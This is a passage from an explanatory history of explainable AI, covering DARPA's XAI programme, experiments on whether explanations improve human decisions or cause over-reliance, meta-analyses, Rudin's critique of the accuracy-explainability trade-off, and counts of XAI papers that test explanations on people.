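This is the Oregon State result closest to what DARPA's operator needs, because participants succeeded by finding fault with the AI rather than by agreeing with it. But both groups had explanations, so the result is stronger evidence for the procedure than for the explanations. A third group that followed the procedure without explanations would have shown how much the explanations contributed. Much of the effect may have come from asking people to commit to a prediction before they saw the program's move, a step the researchers did not test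 separately.

Dodge and colleagues came to see explanation as a kind of education, in which the user needs to do things as well as read. William Clancey had worked on the same idea in the 1970s with GUIDON, his program for medical students.

A later study shows how hard it is to measure what people have learned. In Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, 69 people predicted 17 moves by a program playing an enlarged form of noughts and crosses. Researchers usually mark such predictions right or wrong. Hamid and colleagues also measured how far off each prediction was:

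error = program's score for its own move − program's score for the predicted move

If the program rates its own move at 60, someone who predicts a move it rates at 58 has an error of 2, and someone who predicts a move it rates at 10 has an error of 50, whereas right-or-wrong marking would count both predictions as wrong.

Participants used either the original explanations or a redesigned version. The two groups differed noticeably on only one of the 17 moves with right-or-wrong marking, but on six with the finer measure. Much of the difference came from a new feature that listed the program's top five moves from its previous turn. More than a third of the people who had the list praised it. It helped them on three of the six moves, when the game was going much as before. On the other three, the game had just changed sharply and the list was out of date, but those who had it kept choosing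 from it.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Experiments outside DARPA's programme raised more serious doubts. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that in earlier studies that had found explanations useful, the AI was better at the task than the people were. For example, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1 per cent of the time and the software 87 per cent. People who had the software's explanations reached 74.6 per cent, so the explanations seemed to help, but the software working alone was still more accurate.

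The analyst's invented figures show why this matters. Explanations made her accept 5 per cent more of all the right labels and 40 per cent more of all the wrong ones. If the software gets R labels right out of 100, the change in her number of correct decisions is:

0.05 × R − 0.40 × (100 − R)

At R = 80, the explanations lead her to make four fewer correct decisions. At R = 95, they lead her to make 2.75 more, although she is just as gullible. The break-even point is about 89. Even at R = 95, she makes about 91 correct decisions with explanations, fewer than the software alone. Any persuasive message will appear to improve decisions if the software is accurate enough.

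Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from preparation material for the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the questions. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and the rest also saw explanations: highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the questions. Each group had about 100 people. The team, which included LIME co-inventor Marco Tulio Ribeiro, used LIME to choose many of the highlighted words.

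The results for beer reviews were:

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the AI's recommendation and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw an explanation of the recommendation | 88% |

Bansal and colleagues found that people and the AI did better together than either did alone, so each was catching some of the other's mistakes. But in all three tasks, adding explanations brought no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence figure.

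The averages combined two opposite effects. For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggested that most people could spot those mistakes themselves and so learned to rely on the AI less.

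The researchers tested two remedies. The first was to show some participants the evidence for the opposite answer as well when the AI was unsure. This made people less inclined to follow the AI blindly, but their final decisions were not significantly better. The second was to replace LIME's highlighted words with phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand, which did not help significantly either. People liked the hand-picked version, though. For beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw it rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the confidence figure. DARPA's finding that users prefer explanations could therefore be correct without showing that explanations improve their decisions.

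Turek's conclusion that explanations help more when the AI is wrong is harder to reconcile with these results. The type of mistake may account for the difference, since explanations probably expose an error when the evidence looks absurd but hide it when the evidence looks sensible. If a saliency map shows that a program identified a woodpecker from the bark of a tree, people can easily see that something has gone wrong. But if a beer review begins with praise and ends in disgust, highlighting the praise gives the reader a plausible reason to accept the wrong answer and stop reading. Turek does not say which tasks his conclusion came from, so we can't tell from his summary whether this explains the difference.

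DARPA had hoped that dialogue would improve on one-off explanations. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that explained an AI's advice in conversation. Participants' understanding and trust increased, which partly accounted for a rise in over-reliance. Those who trusted the system more were more likely to switch to its answer, but less likely to stand by their own when they should have. These correlations do not prove that trust caused the mistakes, but they suggest that people can come to understand and trust a system more without trusting it appropriately.

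### Reviews and meta-analyses from 2025 and 2026

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis, combined the results of 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Two thirds of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, so the result mainly reflects how much people said they trusted a system. A stronger correlation would not have been good for people using a bad system, who should not trust it.

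*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers 27 articles on decisions made with AI support. Haag expressed each effect as the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by how widely individual scores vary. On this scale, people who had an AI with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52, but better than people who had the AI without explanations by only 0.09, so nearly all the benefit came from the AI's advice. If individual scores typically vary by 10 percentage points around the average, those effects are about five points and one point.

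Even the one point is doubtful. Haag rated the studies for risk of bias, looking at problems such as unclear random assignment and selective reporting:

| Risk of bias | Added effect of explanations |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

When he left out the studies with a high risk, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. He found no clear difference between explanations that marked important features, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the result. Eleven DARPA teams had worked on different methods, but this evidence suggests that the choice of method matters less than whether the explanation suits the task.

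Haag's average covers only tasks with right and wrong answers, and excludes experiments in which people predicted the AI's behaviour, such as Oregon State's tank game. A small average can also result from large effects in opposite directions, as with the beer reviews. Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 107 experiments and concluded that researchers still lacked a clear account of how explanations change users' perceptions and how those perceptions affect results, a sequence the psychology team had set out for DARPA eight years earlier.

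Some large experiments did find benefits. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues asked 4,302 crowd workers to decide whether radiology reports described something abnormal (*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports*, 2025). They randomly assigned the workers to work alone, with the AI's prediction, or with the prediction and an explanation, and found that explanations improved performance. Medical reports are hard for most people to read, so this result fits DARPA's conclusion that explanations help when the task is difficult enough.

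Explanations may also be more useful before a task than during it. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts made a series of predictions in their own field and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of how the AI generally reached its predictions became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively. DARPA's vehicle operator faces a similar choice, because he must decide before the vehicle sets out which missions to hand over.

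## The disputed trade-off between accuracy and explainability, 2016 to 2026

DARPA planned its programme around what Gunning, in the 2016 call, described as "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. He wrote that the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, were often the least explainable, while the most explainable, such as decision trees, were less accurate. He also drew this trade-off as a chart, which Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers behind the stroke list, later used as her example of blind belief in a myth.

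### A chart without measurements

Gunning showed the chart to would-be applicants the day after the call came out. It plots prediction accuracy on the vertical axis against explainability on the horizontal axis. In the chart, deep learning is the most accurate method and the least explainable, decision trees are the reverse, and methods such as random forests lie in between. He marked explainability "(notional)", so the positions are illustrative rather than measured.

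He used the chart to show what he wanted to change. Beside it, he asked for techniques that would produce more explainable models while keeping "a high level of learning performance", and a November 2017 version of the chart contrasts "Today" with "Tomorrow". So although he called the tension inherent, he expected research to reduce it. DARPA promised on its programme page to give future developers a range of options across the "performance-versus-explainability trade space".

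The chart had reached the press by the end of August 2016. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016) reported that Gunning had presented it at a DARPA conference early that year, months before the call. The magazine's caption stated as fact that "Deep learning is both the most accurate and the least interpretable". Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) reprinted the chart and called it "fictional".

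| Date | Where the chart appeared | What happened to "notional" |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Gunning, slides for applicants | Marked on the explainability axis |
| August 2016 | Nautilus | Missing from the caption |
| November 2017 | Gunning, programme update | Marked on the explainability axis |
| 2018 | Rudin | Caption has "fictional" instead |
| 2019 | Gunning and Aha | In the article's text, but not on the chart or in its caption |
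| July 2021 | Turek, slides | In the chart's title |

DARPA's own staff therefore kept the label, but from 2019 anyone who copied only the chart from the programme's main article would have lost it. Gunning and Aha also changed the sentence that accompanied the chart. The call had said that there "is" a tension, and they wrote that there "seems to be" one. They also described decision trees as "the least accurate", where the call had said "less accurate".

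### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin, who wrote about high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a prisoner, complained that DARPA's chart of accuracy against explainability was not made from data and had no units on either axis. To make such a chart from data, a researcher would have to define explainability, choose the methods and run them all on the same data. The choice of methods could determine the result, and Rudin asked whether it would be fair to compare a 1984 method for building decision trees with a 2018 deep network. A researcher could also create an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it was both simpler and less accurate.

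DARPA could have conceded all of this, since it had labelled the chart notional. The more important question is whether the trade-off exists, and Rudin argued that it often doesn't in structured data, meaning tables whose columns are easy to interpret, such as age or number of missed payments. Once an analyst has prepared such a table well, deep networks and random forests are often no more accurate than a short list of rules or a simple linear model.

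Her own experience came from predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records were very messy and included engineers' free-text notes, accounts of cables going back to the 1890s and a new series of manhole inspections. When the team ran different algorithms on the same version of the data, performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more by studying the results, finding mistakes in the data and starting again. The most accurate final models used only a few meaningful facts. In this case, readable models led to higher accuracy because people could see what needed fixing.

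Nautilus describes a medical case that partly supports both sides. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center tried several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, and neural networks were right most often. But software that generated readable rules produced one that would have sent patients with asthma home. Zachary Lipton used this error as a warning about test scores. The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, but nobody could have read it in their weights. The hospital's most accurate model was unsafe, and the team discovered this only because it had also built a less accurate model with readable rules.

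### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin's best-known argument is that a post hoc explanation of a black-box model must be wrong in some cases if people still need the model. If the explanation matched the model in every case, they could use the explanation instead.

Suppose a lender's black-box model decides on 100 applicants, and a second program explains its decisions with the rule "refuse anyone who missed a payment":

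| Applicants | Number | Black-box model | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 30 | Refuse | Refuse |
| No missed payment, new job | 10 | Refuse | Approve |
| No missed payment, settled job | 60 | Approve | Approve |

The explanation matches the model's decisions on 90 applicants. The model also refused the other ten, who had never missed a payment, so the rule can't explain those decisions. An engineer could add a second rule, "also refuse anyone in a new job", and the explanation would match all 100 decisions. But the lender would no longer need the model, because the two rules make the same decisions.

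Rudin concluded that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can trust neither the explanations nor the model. The point about explanations is convincing, because a loan officer reading one cannot tell whether it is among the wrong ones. The point about the model goes too far, because a lender might have good reason to trust the model from its record on thousands of past loans, even if every explanation of it were poor.

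The argument is also strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model. A statement about one applicant can be exactly true. For example, the lender can check whether her risk would have been 0.30 without the missed payment by running the model again. Rudin did not think such statements were enough. A judge or loan officer often knows something that is missing from the data, such as how serious a crime was. Learning what would have reversed the decision does not tell them how much weight to give that knowledge.

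An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. Journalists at ProPublica alleged that COMPAS, commercial software that predicts whether a person will be arrested again, depended on race. They had built a simple model of its scores that included race. Rudin pointed out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these records, so a model that used race could reproduce the scores fairly well even if COMPAS did not use it. She suggested calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

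She made a related criticism of saliency maps. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute", so neither map explained its label.

### Three rules and more than 130 factors

COMPAS also supplied Rudin's main comparison. Courts across the United States use it in decisions on bail and parole, and it requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A program called Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists (CORELS) learned an alternative from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

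1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reported that the list and COMPAS were equally accurate on the Broward County data. Their rates of false alarms and missed arrests were also similar.

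The short list has a practical advantage too. Staff have to enter the information for COMPAS, and they make typing mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake is:

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

Nearly three quarters of the forms would contain an error. With only three entries on each form, about 3 per cent would. A mistake in one of the three would matter more, but a defendant could easily spot it.

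This comparison is good evidence against buying COMPAS but weak evidence about DARPA's chart. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, without a standard machine learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. COMPAS is a black box because it is a trade secret, whereas DARPA was concerned with models too complicated to follow. A deep network might still have been more accurate than both models in the comparison. Rudin's better evidence about the chart comes from other studies of reoffending, in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate across several definitions of reoffending and types of crime. These results don't show that any of the models is accurate enough to justify keeping someone in jail.

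### Many good models, perhaps a simple one

To explain how three rules could do as well as 130 factors, Rudin started with what she calls the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose accuracy on a dataset is close to the best anyone has achieved. The name comes from the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, she argued, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand.

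An invented example shows why the set may be large. Suppose the best model makes correct predictions for 700 of 1,000 defendants, and a court will accept any model that is right about at least 690. Two acceptable models could each get 310 defendants wrong and disagree about as many as 620, which leaves room for very different models, including simple ones. Now suppose the task is to recognise animals in photographs, the best model gets 990 of 1,000 right, and the minimum is 980. Two acceptable models could disagree about at most 40 photographs, which leaves much less room. A short list of rules about individual points in a photograph would get far fewer than 980 right.

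The argument therefore suggests that simple models should do best where even the best predictions are often wrong, as with crime, credit and some illnesses, but it does not guarantee that an accurate simple model exists. Rudin wrote that she suspected large Rashomon sets were common, partly because very different algorithms often achieve similar results on the same data.

A simple model may also be hard to find. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of:

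share of people misjudged + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty added to a list's score for each rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. A list of three rules that misclassifies 34 per cent of people scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A list of eight rules that misclassifies 31 per cent scores 0.31 + 0.08 = 0.39, so the program selects the shorter list.

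Rudin wrote that checking every possible list could take a modern laptop until the end of the universe, even for a fairly small data set. CORELS uses mathematical results to reject huge numbers of lists without checking them individually, and it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute. Older methods add one condition at a time and never reconsider the model as a whole, so they might use 200 conditions where five would be enough. This helps explain the low position of decision trees on DARPA's chart, since people who tried only the older methods would have seen readable models perform badly.

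Rudin conceded that interpretable models often take more work than black-box ones. Someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as interpretable, and many organisations have nobody with the right training. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a points-based medical score by hand before an algorithm helped him. She thought the effort worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, because the harm from a flawed model outweighs the analyst's extra time. For a film recommendation, a black-box model could easily be the better choice.

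### Tables, images and text

The evidence for Rudin's position is strongest for tabular data, but even there some results go against it. On the stroke records, the random forest was slightly more accurate than the rule list, as DARPA would have expected. Nautilus also reported that Dmitry Malioutov of IBM built a neural network for a large insurance company from its customer records. He offered the company a less accurate rule-based model as well, and it chose the rules, although every percentage point of accuracy mattered to its business. The magazine did not report how large the gap was or how hard IBM had tried to improve the rules, so a better rule-based model may have existed.

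Rudin's argument is harder to make for images, where she accepted that deep learning had brought major gains. Her answer was to change the network so that people can follow how it reaches a result. In one design from her group, the network learns typical parts of each kind of bird from its training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares parts of a new photograph with these examples and adds up the similarities to choose a label. These comparisons are the calculation that produces the label, rather than a post hoc explanation of it.

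Rudin reported that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from, though harder to train. They are only partly readable. A user can see that the network matched one throat to another, but she can't see why it rated the two as alike, because the network learned its own measure of similarity. The result shows that engineers can make an image network more open with little loss of accuracy, but not that a fully readable model can match its accuracy.

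DARPA's teams also found that explanation methods could raise accuracy. Turek cited Guided Zoom, which uses saliency maps to check an image classifier's answers. By then the programme's managers thought that training a network to produce explanations could help it learn, because they give it extra information about each example. But Guided Zoom leaves the network it checks as hard to interpret as before, so although it shows that explanation need not reduce accuracy, it doesn't show that interpretable models are as accurate as deep ones.

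For text, *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) found the trade-off that DARPA had drawn. It compared several models, including BigBird, a neural network of the type behind modern chatbots, and logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and turns the total into a probability. BigBird was the most accurate and logistic regression came second, but logistic regression's explanations scored much better on automatic measures, which involved no users. An explainable boosting machine, which is also fairly readable, was less accurate than either.

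That study measured both of DARPA's axes, but for only one task. BigBird is also far smaller than the language models of 2026, and the gap is surely wider on more demanding work. Neural networks now translate letters and write computer programs every day, which no rule list can do. Rudin had no equivalent of the bird network for language or speech. Nautilus quoted Lipton's more general argument from 2015 that, with enormous datasets, researchers may want models that learn from more features than any person could consciously consider. Requiring that people can follow such a model could remove the reason for building it.

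### Asking users how explainable a model is

DARPA defined explainability by its effect on users, so measuring it properly required asking people. Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) did so for five common algorithms on four datasets, covering high- and low-stakes decisions and tasks where a model chose a category or estimated a number. They found that the trade-off was "much less gradual" than researchers usually assumed, and that it varied with the situation. A ranking of algorithms from one application could therefore be wrong for another.

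The same researchers took this further in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022). According to *Neuer Artikel im International Journal of Information Management erschienen*, a summary from researcher Christian Janiesch's university, TU Dortmund, the algorithms fell into three groups that differed in how explainable users found them. The groups also differed somewhat in accuracy. This supports a looser version of DARPA's idea, in which the trade-off occurs in a few steps rather than continuously. An engineer who switched between two algorithms in the same group might gain accuracy without making the model harder for users to understand.

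Herm and colleagues also warned that a model specialists can interpret is not necessarily explainable to users. This is a problem for Rudin as well as for DARPA. Anyone can probably follow a model made of three rules, but a loan officer may not understand a linear model with 40 weights, even if a statistician does.

### What researchers took for granted

DARPA's 2016 call included interpretable models as one of its three strategies, and in it Gunning gave the method behind Rudin's own stroke list as an example. Among the teams he described in November 2017, the University of Texas at Dallas was working on interpretable models that did not use deep learning, and the University of California, Los Angeles was combining deep networks with more structured representations. Rudin listed DARPA among the funders of her 2018 paper but did not name a programme.

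But DARPA expected these models to be less accurate. Its call justified funding them "even if their performance is less than optimal". Gunning listed six of the eleven teams under deep explanation. Texas A&M planned to use deep models for predictions and simple ones for explanations. If a simple model could imitate the deep one closely enough to explain it, the team might have asked whether the simple model could make the predictions on its own.

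The organisers of a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO also assumed that a good model would need explaining. They told entrants to build a black-box model that predicted who would fail to repay a loan, and then to explain it. Rudin's group instead entered an interpretable model, which added up separate contributions from different facts about the borrower, and won a prize. According to Rudin, interpretable models turned out to be just as accurate as black boxes on FICO's data.

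Rudin believed that many researchers gave up in the same way. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, says that most people who use machine learning never attempt an interpretable model. Neither work gives figures. Rudin also mentioned other reasons, such as university training that covers deep learning but not interpretable methods, and software with few tools for building interpretable models. Companies can also charge for a secret model more easily than for three published rules. The chart was a convenient illustration of a widespread belief, but there is no good evidence that it created the belief.

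The belief in a trade-off outlasted DARPA's programme. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) states that explainability "will always generate a cost", and that requiring it may make predictions worse by pushing developers towards rule-based systems. It predicts that the trade-off will shrink as methods improve. It also counts users' time and computing power as costs, so part of its claim would hold even if accuracy never fell. The paper warns that European court rulings against opaque models could force governments to accept less accurate fraud detection. That warning assumes that readable models are less accurate, which would first have to be shown for fraud records kept in tables.

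Rudin proposed two rules that would have required such evidence. The stricter rule would have banned black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. She acknowledged that applying this rule too broadly could discourage companies from taking part. The milder rule would have required organisations that introduced a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A hospital, for example, could then decide whether any extra accuracy justified using a model that its doctors could not understand.

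## How researchers used and changed DARPA's framing, 2017 to 2026

Researchers outside DARPA's programme adopted its name, its definition, its three technical strategies and its chart of accuracy against explainability. They were much slower to adopt its requirement to test explanations on the people who would use them.

### When "explainable AI" became the usual name

Several groups have counted papers on explainable AI. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) and *Exploring explainable AI* (Sharma, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) both use searches of Scopus, a large database of research papers. *The Evolution of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Santana, Souza and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2024 paper's results. For *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023), Jacovi built a collection from keywords,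 reading lists and citations. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) covers a smaller set of papers, many from leading AI conferences.

| Count | Papers | When the numbers rose |
|---|---|---|
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Scopus, searched in December 2019 | Interest in explaining models spread only from 2017 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 4,781, from 2004 to 2023 | Few until mid-2017, fast growth from 2018 |
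| *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* | Five from 2014 and three from 2015 | Steady rise from 2016, with a jump in 2018 |
| Jacovi | 5,199, up to the end of 2022 | Biggest growth outside computer science in 2016, 2018 and 2021 |

The label therefore became common in 2017 and 2018, soon after DARPA's call, but other events around that time may also have contributed. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME in February, the European Union adopted its data protection law in April, and DARPA issued its call in August. In May 2018, the law took effect and DARPA's teams demonstrated their first systems. Yearly totals can't separate the effects of events in the same year. They are also mostly counts of papers rather than shares of all AI research, so they would have risen somewhat anyway because deep learning was attracting more researchers.

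The choice of words is better evidence of DARPA's influence. Deep learning gave people a reason to want explanations, but researchers already had the word "interpretability" for what they wanted. European law refers to an "explanation" but not to "explainable AI" or XAI. A year before the law took effect, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) wrote in *Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* that the term "explainable AI" had regained traction and was highly visible in DARPA's call and the popular press. They wrote the paper for a workshop on explainable AI. The workshop's web address suggests that David Aha, who later wrote the programme's main article with Gunning, hosted its page on his personal site, so people connected with DARPA were probably also spreading the name in person.

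DARPA's influence on methods looks much weaker. Jacovi lists the ten computer science papers that XAI papers in the same field cite most. LIME comes first with 1.4 per cent of the citations. SHAP, a 2017 method that uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs, comes second with 1.0 per cent. The list also includes Grad-CAM and the papers by Doshi-Velez and Kim on testing and by Tim Miller on the social sciences, but nothing by DARPA's managers. The list understates their influence a little, because many researchers cited the programme's web page or slides, which a database of papers may not include.

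DARPA's teams did not dominate the new field either. The ten most productive XAI researchers in Sharma's count all worked at European institutions, and one of them also worked in Canada. *A bibliometric analysis of the explainable artificial intelligence research field* (Castiello and Mencar, 2018) found that about a third of contributions came from researchers in fuzzy logic, an older branch of AI in which a statement such as "the patient's temperature is high" can be partly true. Some of the apparent growth may therefore be existing work under a new name.

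Web searches are an even less reliable measure. Santana and colleagues found that interest in explainable AI on Google Trends rose sharply in 2025, but the related searches included "Elon Musk XAI", "Grok" and "XAI token". Many of the people searching were looking for Musk's company, xAI.

### DARPA's sentence in later surveys

In their 2019 survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues took their starting definition of XAI from Gunning. The sentence they quoted begins "XAI will create a suite of machine learning techniques", which describes what DARPA planned to fund. They treated it as a definition of the whole field and called it incomplete because it left out purposes such as fairness and finding causes. Although the criticism is fair for a definition, it is strange to fault a research programme for leaving things out, since any programme has to limit its scope.

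Under the replacement definition, an AI system is explainable to a particular group of people if it gives reasons or details that help them understand how it works. DARPA had specified end users as the audience, but the new definition also covers engineers, regulators and people refused a loan, who need different explanations. However, it omits trust and management. A drone would count as explainable if its explanations made its behaviour clear to its operator, even if they didn't help him decide where to send it next.

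Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also thought it hard to measure objectively whether a person had understood something, but possible to measure how far a method had simplified a model, for example by counting its parameters. This made it easier for researchers to define explainability by its audience without testing explanations on that audience.

Other writers shortened Gunning's sentence or changed its meaning. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) notes that XAI has no standard definition and quotes DARPA's goal in full. Three other papers give the goal in altered form: the security survey *XAI for Cybersecurity* (2022), the review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), in which Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues call for replacing the field.

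| Source | What explanations should achieve, according to DARPA or its programme |
|---|---|
| DARPA's 2016 call | Users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI |
| Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021 | People understand AI, trust it more and work efficiently with it |
| *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, 2022 | The same as in the call |
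| *XAI for Cybersecurity*, 2022 | "Stakeholders" understand AI better and trust it appropriately |
| *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2025 | End users have more understanding and trust |
| Santana and colleagues, 2026 | Users have more confidence in advanced AI |
| Afroogh and colleagues, 2026 | Users' trust is calibrated |

These are only a few of thousands of works, but they show how easily the aim shifted from appropriate trust to greater trust. The last four also leave out managing the system, which mattered most to DARPA's vehicle operator. DARPA's staff had already dropped "appropriately" from some of their own documents.

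Schwalbe and Finzel also organised their history of the field around DARPA's two goals (explainable models and users who understand them) and adopted its three technical strategies. They named LIME, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (2015) as prominent ways of achieving the first goal, though two of these methods were public before DARPA announced its goals.

### Mistaken origin stories

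That kind of classification can easily lead to the claim that DARPA paid for the methods. Afroogh and colleagues write that the 2016 programme studied the black-box problem "by funding post-hoc techniques like LIME and Grad-CAM". LIME can't have come from the programme, because Ribeiro and colleagues posted it six months before the call, which cites it as an example. They did have money from a research centre that DARPA helped to sponsor, which may have added to the confusion. The claim is partly right about Grad-CAM, because a DARPA XAI grant supported an extended version, though its developers had published the original before the teams started work.

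In the same passage, Afroogh and colleagues make the more defensible claim that DARPA brought post hoc explanation into the mainstream and left inherently interpretable models as an afterthought. The call included those models among its strategies, but more than half of the teams worked on deep explanation. Still, LIME tops the citation list, which shows that post hoc methods were popular in their own right, and nobody can say how popular they would have been without the programme.

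Some papers also give wrong or misleading dates. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* traces the field to the early 1990s, more than a decade after MYCIN could explain to doctors why it was asking a question. Santana and colleagues date the EU's data protection law to 2018, when it took effect, but legislators had finished it before DARPA issued its call. The later date makes the law look like a response to the same wave of interest as DARPA's first results. Several surveys are more accurate, including those on cybersecurity and concept-based explanation, which both credit the term "explainable AI" to van Lent's 2004 paper and mention the older work on expert systems.

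### Miller's complaint

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg took their title from a book by Alan Cooper, who argued that programmers design software for themselves because nobody else is in charge of design. They thought explainable AI was going the same way, with most researchers "building explanatory agents for ourselves, rather than for the intended users". This is a problem because people who understand neural networks are poor judges of which explanations would help non-experts.

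To check this, the three researchers looked at the workshop's reading list of 23 papers. They excluded one survey of psychology and five papers they judged off topic. Of the remaining 17 papers, 11 cited no research on how people explain things, and only one built its method on such research. Four reported tests on people, 10 did not, and three were reviews or position papers with nothing to test. The sample is small, and the researchers said it was only illustrative.

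They then described findings that AI researchers could use:

- People who ask why something happened usually mean "why this rather than that?" If Mr Jones opens the window, "because he was hot" is no help to someone who wonders why he didn't turn on the air conditioning.
- People don't want every cause. They pick one or two, often the unusual ones, and the listener fills in the rest.
- Listeners care about more than whether a cause is likely to be true. They also judge an explanation by whether it is simple, relevant and consistent with what they already know.
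- An explanation is part of a conversation, so the speaker should say only what is relevant and no more than the listener needs.

Gunning's second question, why the program did not give a different answer, already had the form "this rather than that". The finding about simplicity is more awkward. Miller and his colleagues suggested that simpler explanations might be more useful if the main goal was to establish trust. But if people prefer a simple explanation to a more likely one, a developer can also use simple explanations to make people trust a system more than they should.

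Miller, Howe and Sonenberg did not aim their complaint at DARPA. They praised the call's emphasis on testing with people, and accepted that not every paper needed such a test. In his longer review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller thanks Robert Hoffman of DARPA's psychology team for comments. Miller repeated the complaint in an invited talk, printed in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), saying that most work in the field was "ignorant of the social sciences".

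### How many papers test explanations on people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger count from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works mainly for the US military. The researchers spent three months designing a search of the Scopus database with a librarian, then read the papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned some kind of evaluation by people.

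| Papers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the general search for XAI | 18,254 | 100% |
| Mention evaluation, testing or feedback by people | 253 | 1.39% |
| On topic | 237 | 1.30% |
| Tested the explanations on people | 128 | 0.70% |

An MIT Lincoln Laboratory news article about the study gives the last number as 126, which also rounds to 0.7 per cent. In it, Ashley Suh said the team had expected 30 or 40 per cent.

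The 0.7 per cent is almost certainly too low, because the researchers counted the other 18,001 papers as untested without reading them. They read only papers that contained a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". Their search terms did not include "study", so they would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study with forty doctors". Suh and colleagues wrote that even a tenfold error would bring the share to just 7 per cent.

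Smaller surveys, in which researchers read every paper, found higher shares of papers with user tests. According to Suh and colleagues, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* reviewed 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five included such tests. Another review, of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, found that 17 had none. In the 2017 reading list, four of the 14 papers that could have included a user test did. Suh and colleagues report that none did, which contradicts the table in the 2017 paper. Most XAI papers probably include no test on people, but the share with one is probably well above 1 per cent.

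The count among the 237 papers does not depend on this guess. All of them used words that suggested people had taken part in an evaluation, but 54 per cent had tested their explanations on people. Of the other 46 per cent, some had compared their results with labels people had written earlier, or had trained a model on data from people. Others said their system was explainable by design and needed no test.

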